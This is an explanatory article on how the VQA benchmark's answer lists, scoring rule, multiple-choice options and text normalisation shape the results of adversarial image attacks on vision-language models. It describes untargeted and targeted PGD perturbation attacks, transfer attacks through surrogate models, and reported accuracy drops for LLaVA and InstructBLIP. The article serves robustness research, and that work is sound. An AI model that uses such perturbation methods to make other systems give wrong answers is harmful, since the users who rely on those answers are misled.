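# Testing attacks on visual question answering: how the VQA benchmark's answer lists and language priors affect the results

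## What the VQA benchmark contains and how attacks are tested on it

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and has to give the answer. One photograph in a widely used VQA dataset shows a dog by its food bowl, and "on floor" and "near food bowl" are both reasonable answers to the question "Where is the dog?" Kafle and Kanan (2016) reviewed the early work in *Visual Question Answering* and found that such questions can require a system to recognise objects, count them, name their colours and sometimes work out why a girl is crying. They saw help for blind people as the most immediate use of VQA.

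The dog example comes from the VQA benchmark, which researchers at Virginia Tech, Microsoft Research and Facebook AI Research first released in 2015. Researchers mainly use it to compare systems, but they also use it to measure how easily someone can make a system answer wrongly by tampering with the image, which is known as an adversarial attack. The benchmark's format suits comparing systems fairly well, but it has side effects in attack tests because of how the questions and answers were produced.

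### Collecting the questions and answers

The photographs come from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of pictures that show several objects in their usual surroundings. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) took 204,721 of them and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three questions about each. They also made 50,000 cartoon scenes with 150,000 questions, which most later work does not use.

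Interesting questions were hard to collect because simple ones such as "What color is the cat?" come to mind so easily. In pilot studies, the team asked workers for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot version produced the most varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already name objects, scenes, facial expressions and colours, and told workers, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" Each question had to be easy for a person to answer with the image and impossible without it. Workers also saw the questions others had already written for the same image and had to write something different. They did not always follow the rule about needing the image, and many of the answers can be guessed.

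Ten other people then answered each question while looking at the image. The instructions were to answer with a brief phrase, to write numbers as digits, and to write only "yes" or "no" where that was enough. Workers who did not know the answer had to give their best guess, so some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are guesses. The ten answers form the question's ten-answer list, and a model's score for an answer depends on how many of the ten people gave it.

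Agrawal and colleagues wanted ten answers to each question because a question can have several right answers. "White", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same wall. People also sometimes disagree, even about a yes or a no. Kafle and Kanan print the full list for the dog, in which two people wrote "on floor" and the other eight each wrote something different, from "inside" and "feeding station" to "in front of gray bowl, to right of trash can". Most lists vary less than this, and a question about a photograph has 2.70 different answers on average.

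The benchmark has 614,163 questions about the photographs and 7,984,119 answers, or thirteen per question. Ten of the thirteen are the ones just described. The other three come from people who saw only the question, and the designers needed them for the multiple-choice format described below. Kafle and Kanan report that the questions are divided into 248,349 for training, 121,512 for validation and 244,302 for testing. The test answers are not public, so anyone who needs the answer lists on their own computer, as people running attack evaluations normally do, has to use the training and validation questions.

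### What the answers consist of

The answers are very short. Among those for photographs, 89.32% are a single word, 6.91% have two words and 2.74% have three.

The benchmark also divides questions by answer type into yes/no, number and other. Yes/no questions make up 38.37% of the total, and 58.83% of their answers are "yes". Number questions make up 12.31%, and their most common answer is "2", with 26.04% of the answers. The remaining questions, roughly half of the total, are classed as "other" and ask about colours, objects, sports, rooms, materials and animals, among other subjects. The most common answer of this type, "white", accounts for 1.68% of all answers in the dataset, far less than "yes" or "no".

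These proportions matter for attacks because the types differ in how many wrong answers are plausible. A model that an attack has stopped from answering "frisbee" could give almost any other answer, but one that has stopped answering "yes" will very likely answer "no". Those are the only two plausible answers for well over a third of the benchmark.

### Open-ended answers and the 18 options

Agrawal and colleagues offered the same questions in two formats. In the open-ended format the model has to come up with the answer itself. In the multiple-choice format it picks from 18 options, and the designers put these together from several places:

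- The correct option is the most common of the ten human answers.
- Three plausible wrong options come from the people who saw only the question. Where those people did not supply three different answers, the designers took more from similarly worded questions.
- Ten options are the most popular answers in the whole dataset. For photographs these are "yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green".
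- Correct answers to randomly drawn other questions fill the remaining places.

Every question's options include the popular answers, so that a model cannot recognise a yes/no question just by finding "yes" and "no" in the list. The correct, plausible and popular answers fill at most 14 places, and fewer when the groups overlap, so every question has at least four random options. As a result, some options do not fit the question. For "Where is the kid pointing?", the model can choose "up" or "park", but also any of the ten popular answers, "floor mat", or "so people don't get wet".

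This format affects attack tests in two ways. Most of the 18 options are not serious candidates, so one option can be a much stranger target for an attack than another. A supposedly wrong option can also earn credit, because the ten people may have given several different answers, and a less common one still counts if it is among the 18.

### Later versions and related datasets

In 2017, a rebalanced version of the benchmark, v2, raised the number of questions to about 1.1 million. Recent attack papers generally use v2 in the open-ended format and often also report results on three related datasets.

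VizWiz is the dataset closest to VQA in method. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, adapted the 2015 procedure and collected ten answers to each of 31,173 questions that blind people had spoken into their phones about pictures they had just taken. Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), in *OK-VQA*, collected some 14,000 questions that need outside knowledge, such as which American president has a connection with the teddy bear. They asked five workers per question instead of ten, so OK-VQA's answer lists are not quite the same as VQA's. TextVQA contains questions about writing that appears in the image.

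### How an attack test works

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, usually between 0 and 255. An attacker changes each value slightly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any one value. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

Attack researchers keep ε this small so that a person looking at the altered picture notices nothing and would answer as before. The test relies on this because the evaluator scores the model against the original ten-answer list, without collecting new answers for the altered image. This is fair only as long as the original answers still fit.

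Random noise within the budget usually does little harm, so the attacker has to search for a harmful change. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, set out the usual formulation. Let x be the image, p the question, y the correct answer and δ the change to the image. The loss L(x, p, y) measures how improbable the model finds the answer y: it adds up −log P over the words of y, where P is the probability that the model gives to each word after the ones before it. An untargeted attack tries to make the answer wrong in any way, and a targeted attack tries to produce one chosen answer, y*. In symbols:

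- Untargeted: choose δ to make L(x + δ, p, y) as large as possible, with no colour value changing by more than ε.
- Targeted: choose δ to make L(x + δ, p, y*) as small as possible, under the same limit.

If the correct answer is "on floor" and the model answers "on sofa", "zebra" or gibberish, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack meant to produce "on roof" has failed.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. In an untargeted attack, the attacker then moves every value one small step in that direction. The attacker moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit, then repeats the process. Some papers use 20 rounds, while others use 100 or more.

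Computing the gradient requires full access to the model, including its parameters, which researchers call the white-box setting. An attacker without such access can build the altered image on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, trained their own surrogate. It turns an image and a question into a single list of numbers that lies close to the corresponding list for the right answer. They then altered both the image, with ε = 8/255, and the wording of the question so that the two lists moved apart. They tested the altered pairs on several other systems without adapting them to any one system.

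Attacks tend to weaken when transferred to another model, and targeted attacks can weaken far more. In a privacy experiment reported in *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, would reply "Unknown" to intrusive questions. They used their own questions, compared each reply with the model's earlier reply rather than with a ten-answer list, and allowed a generous perturbation budget of 16/255. On BLIP-2, 93.0% of the replies became "Unknown". On InstructBLIP, a related model, the same method changed 53.8% of the replies but turned only 9.6% into "Unknown". On LLaVA-1.5, which has a different design, it changed only 10.4%.

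Bai and colleagues' percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacked samples that meet the evaluator's definition of success. That definition differs between papers. The other common measure is accuracy under attack, which is the model's score on the same questions about the altered images. Papers on the VQA benchmark often report it because the benchmark's scoring program computes it without any further decisions by the evaluator.

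### Why attack researchers use the benchmark

Automatic scoring is probably a large part of the benchmark's appeal, since an attack evaluation may involve thousands of altered images at several perturbation budgets, which is a lot of answers to check by hand. Image captions are much harder to score automatically because many quite different descriptions can fit the same picture, whereas a one-word answer seems to leave less room for disagreement. Kafle and Kanan describe a case in which a common automatic measure ranked machine-written captions above human ones, although only 23.3% of human judges thought the machine's captions were equal or better.

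Researchers have also always had plenty of models to attack. The 2016 review lists open-ended scores on the benchmark for eighteen systems. Most systems of that period were classifiers that chose from a fixed set of frequent answers, so researchers could apply attacks designed for image classifiers with few changes. Today they usually attack open models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which join an image encoder to a large language model and answer in free text. These models' parameters are public, so researchers can run white-box attacks without asking the developers for access.

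Three recent papers still use the benchmark this way. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies images that mislead a model on many questions at once. The other two, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and a paper by Malik and colleagues, test defences and include attacks on an undefended LLaVA for comparison. All the figures below are for undefended models under untargeted white-box attacks on v2.

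| Evaluation | Model | Sample | ε | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 32 images with 50 questions each | 8/255 | 78.00 | 42.41 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | 1,000 samples | 2/255 | 76.7 | 7.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | 1,000 samples | 4/255 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| Malik and colleagues, simpler attack | LLaVA | 500 images | 4/255 | 75.46 | 28.40 |
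| Malik and colleagues, simpler attack | LLaVA | 500 images | 8/255 | 75.46 | 26.34 |
| Malik and colleagues, stronger attack | LLaVA | 500 images | 8/255 | 75.46 | 0 |

The models' scores start within three points of each other and fall to between 0 and 42 after the attacks. Differences in budget don't explain the ranking, since the highest remaining score came from an attack with one of the largest budgets. That score is high partly because Zhang and colleagues attempted a harder task, in which a single altered image had to spoil the answers to 50 questions at once, and ran the search for only 20 rounds.

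The last two rows are more informative because the model, images and budget are the same. In the simpler attack, Malik and colleagues ran 100 rounds against only one of the human answers. In the stronger one, they targeted several of the human answers, then attacked the surviving samples again with more precise arithmetic. These two figures don't show how much each change contributed. But an attack on one answer does nothing in particular to stop the model from giving another answer on the list, which also earns credit on the benchmark.

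## Scoring an answer against ten human answers

When an attack changes a model's output from one human answer to another, how much credit the model keeps depends on the benchmark's scoring rule, VQA accuracy.

### The formula and its averaged version

Agrawal and colleagues define the score for one answer as

VQA accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. One match earns a third of the credit, two matches earn two thirds, and three or more earn all of it. A model's score on the benchmark is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage.

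According to a footnote, the benchmark averages a model's score over every set of nine people that can be drawn from the ten. This is meant to treat models and people alike. A person on the list can only be compared with the other nine, so the official code also compares the model with nine people at a time.

There are ten such sets, each of which leaves out one person. If n people gave the model's answer, then n of the sets leave out one of those people and contain n − 1 matches. The other 10 − n sets contain all n matches. The average is therefore

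[n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10

| People who gave the answer | Sets that lose a match | Sets that keep every match | Averaged score | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0 | 9 × 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 × 1/3 | 8 × 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 × 2/3 | 7 × 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 × 1 | 6 × 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The official score is 0.3 per match, up to 1, so full credit takes four matches, although most descriptions of the benchmark give the number as three. Even *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), which print the averaged formula, describe an answer as correct if at least three people agree.

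The official code uses the averaging version, as do several programs derived from it, including Qwen's *vqa_eval.py*, Facebook's *m4c evaluator*, which LLaVA's developers use for TextVQA, and a metric hosted by Hugging Face. The simple formula appears in AllenNLP, a library of language and vision models, and in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.evaluation.metrics.multimodal_metric*. OpenMMLab's code gives each of the ten answers a weight of 0.1 and divides the total weight of the matches by 0.3, which also gives n/3.

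The two versions never differ by more than 0.1 on a question, and they give the same score when an answer has four or more matches. An attack that moves a model from common answers to rarer ones will look slightly stronger under the averaged version. The difference can matter when two papers' results are a point or two apart. An evaluator should at least use the same code before and after the attack.

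### Preparing the text for comparison

The code compares answers as strings of characters, so it first removes differences that don't matter. VQA's *Results Format Overview*, which documents the official code, lists these steps:

1. Change all letters to lowercase.
2. Remove full stops, except in decimals such as "2.5".
3. Change number words to digits, so that "two" becomes "2".
4. Remove the articles "a", "an" and "the".
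5. Add missing apostrophes to contractions, so that "dont" becomes "don't".
6. Replace other punctuation with a space, but keep apostrophes and colons. A comma between digits disappears without leaving a space, so "100,978" becomes "100978".

Apostrophes stay because "girl's" would otherwise turn into "girls", and colons stay because people use them to write times. After these steps "The couch." and "couch" are the same answer.

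The programs cover less than the list suggests. They convert number words only up to ten, so "eleven" does not match "11". They also convert "none" to "0", which makes sense for "How many dogs are there?" but less for "What is he holding?"

The official description also says that the human answers go through the same processing. The Hugging Face, OpenMMLab and Facebook programs do this, but Qwen's copy applies only the punctuation steps to the human answers, and skips even those when all ten answers are identical. If people wrote "none" and the model also answers "none", the code changes only the model's answer to "0", so the model gets no credit for matching them. If all ten people wrote "t-shirt", the code changes only the model's "t-shirt" to "t shirt", and a perfect answer scores 0. Such cases are probably rare, but they can give a model a score of 0 on a question it answered correctly,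 and an attack can't lower that score any further.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What is the man sitting on?" and five people answered "couch", three "sofa", one "bench" and one "chair". The possible answers score as follows.

| Model's answer | Matches | Averaged score | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| sofa | 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| bench | 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
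| chair | 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| bed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an attack changes the model's answer from "couch" to "sofa", the score drops by 0.1 under the official rule and stays the same under the simple one. A change to "chair" lowers the score by 0.7, and only a change to an answer like "bed" reduces it to zero.

But "settee" also scores 0, even though it means the same as "couch". So does "on the couch", which becomes "on couch" and matches none of the ten answers. A score of 0 means that nobody on the list used those words, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. An attack that changed the model's answer from "couch" to "settee" would look like a complete success, even though the model still identified the furniture correctly.

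Real lists have the same problem. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues print several in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018). In one, five people wrote "hot dogs" and two wrote "hot dog", so a model loses 0.4 for answering in the singular. In another, six people wrote "refrigerator" and four wrote "fridge", and both answers earn full credit. *VQAv2*, from the documentation of the current evaluation tool EvalScope, shows a v2 list for the question "Where is he looking?" Seven people answered "down", and the other three answered "table", "at table" and "skateboard". The code counts "table" and "at table" separately, so each is worth 0.3.

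EvalScope also reports a second score, exact match against the set of available answers. If any match is enough, as the description suggests, "skateboard" scores 0.3 on the first measure and 1 on the second. An attack that changed the model's answer from "down" to "skateboard" would lower the first score considerably but leave the second unchanged.

### Why the designers chose exact matching

Agrawal and colleagues considered more forgiving methods, including Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They rejected Word2Vec because it often groups words that a VQA score has to keep apart, such as "left" and "right".

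They also rejected machine translation measures such as BLEU, which count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. These measures are meant for whole sentences, and for a one-word answer they can only show whether the word matches. They had also proved unreliable for image captions.

Wu-Palmer similarity (WUPS), a more lenient score, compares two words by their positions in a tree of meanings. In Kafle and Kanan's examples, it works well for "bald eagle" and "eagle", which get 0.96, but "white" and "black" get 0.91, and "raven" and "writing desk" get 0.4. Users of WUPS usually multiply any score below 0.9 by 0.1, which reduces the score for "raven" and "writing desk" to 0.04 but leaves "white" and "black" at 0.91. This would be a serious flaw in an attack test, since changing the colour a model reports is an obvious attack to try.

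The ten answers are meant to make up for the strictness of exact matching. If enough people answer, the common alternatives should appear on the list. This works for "couch" and "sofa" in the example, but a less common word is listed only if one of the ten people happened to use it.

### Human agreement and why 100% is out of reach

The benchmark measures human agreement by scoring each person's answer against the others' answers in the same way. In the couch example, each of the five people who wrote "couch" agrees with four others and scores 1. Each of the three who wrote "sofa" agrees with two others and scores 0.67. The people who wrote "bench" and "chair" score 0. People therefore average only 70% on this question, even though they all found it easy.

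| Human agreement | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
| v2 | 80.83 | 95.48 | 81.29 | 67.97 |

The v1 figures come from Agrawal and colleagues, and the v2 figures from *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (2021). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the lower scores outside yes/no questions may be due to exact matching, which doesn't account for synonyms or plurals. In their breakdown by opening words, people score 86.06% on questions that begin with "what color", but only 43.56% on "where" questions and 21.50% on "why" questions.

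A question with three different answers, close to the average of 2.70, can still allow a perfect score, because eight of the ten people may have given the same one. But a perfect score is impossible when too few people gave the same answer. At most two people gave the same answer to "Where is the dog?", so no model can score more than 0.6 on it. Kafle and Kanan found that for over 59% of "why" questions, fewer than three people gave the same answer. Even a model that always gave the most common human answer would lose credit on all of these questions.

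A model can also score above the human figures. One that has learned from thousands of training questions that people usually write "couch" scores 1 where the average person scores 0.70. In *Achieving Human Parity*, the best model reaches 81.26% on v2, just above the human 80.83%. It leads on "other" questions, with 72.67% against 67.97%, but trails on yes/no and number questions. "Other" answers vary most in wording, so at least part of its lead probably comes from predicting which words people use.

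An undefended LLaVA scores about 76% before an attack, but wrong answers account for only part of the missing 24%. The model also loses credit on questions where no answer can earn full credit, and when it gives a correct answer in unusual words.

### Yes/no questions with two correct answers

Kafle and Kanan found that in more than 13% of the yes/no questions in v1, more than three people said "yes" and more than three said "no", so a model earns full credit for either answer. One of their examples is "Would you like to fly in that?", to which four people said "yes" and six said "no".

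Giving the opposite answer also loses fewer points when the split is less even. The table shows the averaged scores when everyone answers either "yes" or "no". The last column gives the score of the average person on the list.

| Split | Majority answer | Minority answer | Loss if the model switches | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
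| 8 to 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 6 to 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

An attack can thus reverse the model's answer without lowering its accuracy, which also makes successful attacks harder to count. The last column shows why a high human agreement score on yes/no questions doesn't mean people agree. If everyone answers "yes" or "no", the human score on a question can't fall below about 87%, and it is 100% when people are evenly divided.

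The rule also rewards a model that always answers "yes". Kafle and Kanan put its score on the yes/no questions in v1 at 71%, and Agrawal and colleagues measured 70.81%. "Yes" is the majority answer to about 58% of these questions. The other 13 points must come from questions where a minority of people answered "yes".

The most common answer is sometimes wrong. When asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?", five people answered "yes", which doesn't answer the question but earns full credit. "Handstand", which one person gave, earns 0.3.

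A count of evenly divided yes/no questions in v2 is hard to find, and the human agreement of 95.48% can't replace one, for the reason just given. People seem to disagree about as often in v2 as in v1. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten answers were identical for 35% of the validation questions in v1 and 33% in v2. In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024) found more than one answer to 3,248 of 5,303 questions in one v2 sample and to 15,408 of 25,994 in another. That is about 60% of each sample, a little below the 67% implied by Jolly and colleagues' figure for v2.

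Evaluators can't assume that the 71% for always saying "yes" holds for v2, because v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers. They don't need published figures for either number. A short program can count the divided questions in the sample they plan to attack.

### Why people answer differently

How to score a question whose ten answers differ depends on why people disagreed. Both answers deserve credit if people used two words for the same thing, but perhaps neither does if they were guessing. *Visual Question* (2016) examined 369,861 questions from v1 and found that the most common outcome was for all ten people to give the same answer, although up to three different answers were also common. People disagreed on questions of every answer type, and the reasons included a need for expert skill, ambiguous questions and mistakes.

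Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, measured how common such reasons are. They took 15,034 questions from v2 and 29,921 from VizWiz, all with at least two different answers. Five workers looked at each question with its image and ten answers, then chose from nine reasons for the differences. The researchers accepted a reason if at least two workers chose it. Over both datasets:

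- 81.3% of the questions were ambiguous, meaning that a clear image and a valid question allowed more than one interpretation.
- 72.9% had answers that differed in their level of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing".
- 68.3% had synonyms among the answers.
- About 1.1% had a careless answer to a simple question.

VizWiz supplied two thirds of the questions, but the main reasons people's answers differed were about equally common in both datasets. The largest differences were in difficult questions (about 12% in VQA v2 and 3% in VizWiz) and poor images (2.6% in VQA v2 and 23.8% in VizWiz).

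The percentages add up to far more than 100 because the answers to most questions differed for several reasons, usually three. In v2, "Where are the baby elephants?" received the answers "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", which can all be true at once. The designers may have encouraged such disagreement, since Bhattacharya and colleagues thought that some workers had written ambiguous questions to stump the robot.

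Careless answers are so rare that removing them would hardly change the scores. Synonyms and different levels of detail are common enough to be a bigger concern for attack tests, because a slightly disturbed model can easily move from one correct description to another. If it answers "plane" before the attack and "Boeing" afterwards, the drop in its score depends on how many people named the make. *VQA Therapy* (2023) offers another way to examine such cases, by checking whether the different answers refer to the same part of the image. For example, "couch" and "sofa" would refer to the same part, but "couch" and "bench" might not.

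### Scores that weigh the whole list

Jolly and colleagues proposed a replacement for VQA accuracy called MaSSeS, which stands for majority, subjectivity and semantic similarity.

The majority part divides the number of people who gave the model's answer by the number who gave the most common answer. In the couch example, "couch" gets 5/5 = 1, "sofa" 3/5 = 0.6, and "bench" and "chair" 1/5 = 0.2. The most common answer always earns full credit, so a model can score 100% even on the dog question. If six people answer "no" and four answer "yes", "no" gets 1 and "yes" gets 0.67, whereas VQA accuracy gives both full credit.

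The subjectivity part measures how much the ten people agreed. It is 1 if they all gave the same answer and 0 if every answer was different. Jolly and colleagues define it using the Wasserstein distance, the amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another. In all their worked examples it equals (m − 1)/9, where m is the number of people who gave the most common answer. For the couch list that is 4/9, or 0.44. Multiplying it by the majority score makes questions with little agreement count for less. The subjectivity measure is fairly crude, since a list divided 5, 4 and 1 gets the same value as one divided 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

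The similarity part uses word embeddings to merge answers with related meanings before the other two calculations. Agrawal and colleagues rejected this kind of representation. Merging "couch" and "sofa" would change the scores as follows.

| Answer | VQA accuracy (averaged) | Majority | Majority × subjectivity | The same with "couch" and "sofa" merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
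| sofa | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| bench | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| chair | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator has to choose how similar two answers must be before they merge. Jolly and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7. In one of their examples, people split six to four between "no" and "yes", but at 0.7 the method merges the two answers and treats the split as complete agreement. The benchmark's designers had feared a similar error with "left" and "right". With "yes" and "no" merged, an attack that reversed the model's answer would not lower its score.

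On v2, the tested model had a VQA accuracy of 51.6%. Its majority score alone was 49.5%, so giving less credit to minority answers made little difference on average. Its full MaSSeS score was 41.8% with the strict threshold and 54.5% with the tolerant one. The majority score seems the most useful part for attack tests because it has no threshold and shows when an attack moves the model from a common answer to a rare one. An attack doesn't change a question's subjectivity value, so that value only affects how much each question counts.

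Kafle and Kanan describe two simpler alternatives, which an earlier dataset, DAQUAR, used with about five answers per question. One gives credit for matching any person's answer, and the other gives more credit for more popular answers. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) uses a language model to judge the answers, which is mainly of interest for long replies.

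Lan and colleagues compared the whole list of human answers with the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. They also used people's confidence in their answers, which VQA accuracy ignores. Each of the ten people had said "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they thought their answer was correct, and the researchers converted these responses into confidence values of 1, 0.5 and 0.01. They left out questions with only one distinct answer and divided the rest into three equal groups.

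BEiT3, a strong model, had a VQA accuracy of 92.1% on the questions where people were most confident, 84.5% on the middle group and 75.9% where they were least confident. The accuracy of LXMERT, an older model, fell from 76.1% to 57.6%. Lan and colleagues conclude that uncertain questions are harder for models. But the least confident group also had more distinct answers per question, 4.82 against 3.06 in BEiT3's sample, so some of the decline may be because full credit was harder to get on those lists. Two attack evaluations that sample different questions can differ for the same reason, even on unaltered images.

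Their other measures gave a different result. One was total variation distance, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of human answers and is 0 when the two are identical. For BEiT3 it was 0.455 on the most confident group and 0.416 on the least confident one, so the model came closest to the human distribution on the questions where its accuracy was lowest. Such a measure could also detect an attack that moves probability from "couch" to "bed" but leaves "couch" as the top answer, in which case VQA accuracy would stay at 1.0.

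## Scoring models that choose from a list and models that reply in free text

Exact matching works best when a model answers in the same brief style as the ten people who answered the question. Most early models had to answer this way because they could only choose from a fixed set of common answers. Language models write their own replies, and "The man is sitting on a couch" scores 0 even if all ten people wrote "couch". The output format therefore affects both a model's score before an attack and how an attack can lower it.

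### Three output formats

Agrawal and colleagues' 2015 model is a classifier that assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers and outputs the most probable one. These 1,000 answers cover 82.67% of the training and validation answers, although people gave 23,234 different one-word answers to the questions about photographs. Ji, Si and colleagues report in *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering* (2024) that the 2,000 most common training answers in v2 are enough for about 94% of its validation questions.

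When a classifier is wrong, its answer is still a common one, such as "chair" or "2". It can't produce gibberish or put the right answer in a full sentence. It also can't give a correct answer that isn't on its list, so it gets some questions wrong even without an attack.

In the second format, the model chooses from given options. The benchmark offers 18 per question, and the 2015 classifier picks the one it gives the highest probability. Agrawal and colleagues' best model scored 57.75% on open-ended questions and 62.70% with options. The yes/no score barely changed (80.50% against 80.52%), but the score on "other" questions rose from 43.08% to 53.01%. The options rule out many of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given. In the same way, they could prevent an attack from succeeding when the attack makes an answer outside the 18 the most probable one. Newer datasets usually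 offer a few lettered options and ask for the letter.

A language model that replies in free text can be wrong in many more ways than one that chooses from a list. It may name another object, refuse to answer, describe a different part of the picture or produce nonsense. It may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

| Format | Possible wrong outputs | Score for random guessing |
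|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 1,000 answers | Another common answer | At most 0.27% |
| 18 options | Another option, even one that doesn't fit the question | 5.6% if one option earns full credit |
| Four lettered options | Another letter, or a reply without a letter | 25% |
| Free text | Any text, or none | Practically 0 |

A random choice among 1,000 answers scores at most 0.27% on average, because people give an average of 2.70 different answers per question and each earns at most 1. With 18 options, guessing scores 11.1% on a yes/no question on which people split six to four, double the usual score, because both "yes" and "no" earn full credit.

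If an attack made a model guess at random, the model would score about 25% on questions with four lettered options and almost nothing on open-ended questions. But attacked models don't necessarily guess at random. A model that answered "yes" to every question would score 29.66% on VQA v1, in both the multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

### Correct replies that exact matching rejects

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* measures how often exact matching rejects answers that people accept. The researchers collected about 22,100 answers from four models on three datasets: VQA v2, OK-VQA and VG-QA, which has only one reference answer per question. Five people judged each answer while looking at the image. For 16.33% of the questions, at least four of them accepted the answer but its VQA accuracy was below 0.5. For only 1.72%, people rejected an answer that scored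 above 0.5.

The researchers then examined 400 of the wrongly rejected answers. The main reasons were as follows, and some answers had more than one.

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25% | Sticks that are for "balance", "pushing" or "skating" |
| Too much or too little detail, or extra words | 27.75% | "on the right" and "right" |
| Synonyms | 21.0% | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
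| A poor question or a very general reply | 18.0% | "many" for a number of sheep |
| The same word in another form | 5.75% | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
| A broader or narrower term | 5.0% | "vegetables" and "carrots" |

In 8.25% of the cases the researchers thought that the people were wrong and the low score was right.

Scoring fails most severely when models answer in full sentences. Ji and colleagues scored several models on the open-ended questions of A-OKVQA, another dataset that requires outside knowledge. They used both exact matching and their own evaluator, SFVE, which compares answers by meaning.

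| Model | Exact matching | SFVE |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.6 | 72.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.4 | 74.3 |
| LXMERT | 37.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 54.9 | 83.5 |

mPLUG-Owl scored 0.0 because it always replied in sentences. LXMERT, an older model that had learned the short answer style from v2, beat three of the newer models under exact matching but came last under SFVE. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful. An attack evaluation of mPLUG-Owl with exact matching would be pointless here, since the attack would have no score left to lower.

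A simple way to score longer replies is to look for the reference answer anywhere in the text. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes this as a more practical form of exact matching for wordy models. If the reference answer is "couch", this method would accept "The man is sitting on a couch", but also "There is no couch". *MagiC* (2025), a benchmark for visual reasoning, warns that matching can reward a reference word that happens to occur in a long reply. This is a particular risk after an attack, because a model that lists ten pieces of furniture has a good chance of including the right one.

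### Asking for a single word or phrase

Most evaluators avoid the problem of full-sentence replies by telling the model to answer briefly. The attack paper *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses the instruction "Give an answer using a single word or phrase." LLaVA's scores of about 76% before an attack would be impossible if it usually replied in sentences.

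Ji and colleagues object that such an instruction can lower a model's performance and puts models that follow instructions poorly at a disadvantage. The score then partly measures how well a model follows the instruction. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation* argues that the answers need reshaping because the metric is flawed, and that researchers should not have to adapt their models to it.

The instruction can also interfere with the attack. An untargeted attack can make the correct answer, say "couch", less probable just by making "The" a more probable first word. The model may then reply "The man is sitting on a couch" and score 0, although it still recognises the couch. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but an evaluator can get a rough idea by comparing reply lengths before and after the attack.

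Direct comparisons of scores on the VQA benchmark with and without the short-answer instruction are hard to find, but multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of how sensitive models are to the prompt. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five datasets with 48 versions of the same prompt. They combined four kinds of labels (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the labels and three ways of separating the options. They also controlled for the order of the options, which is known to affect the choice.

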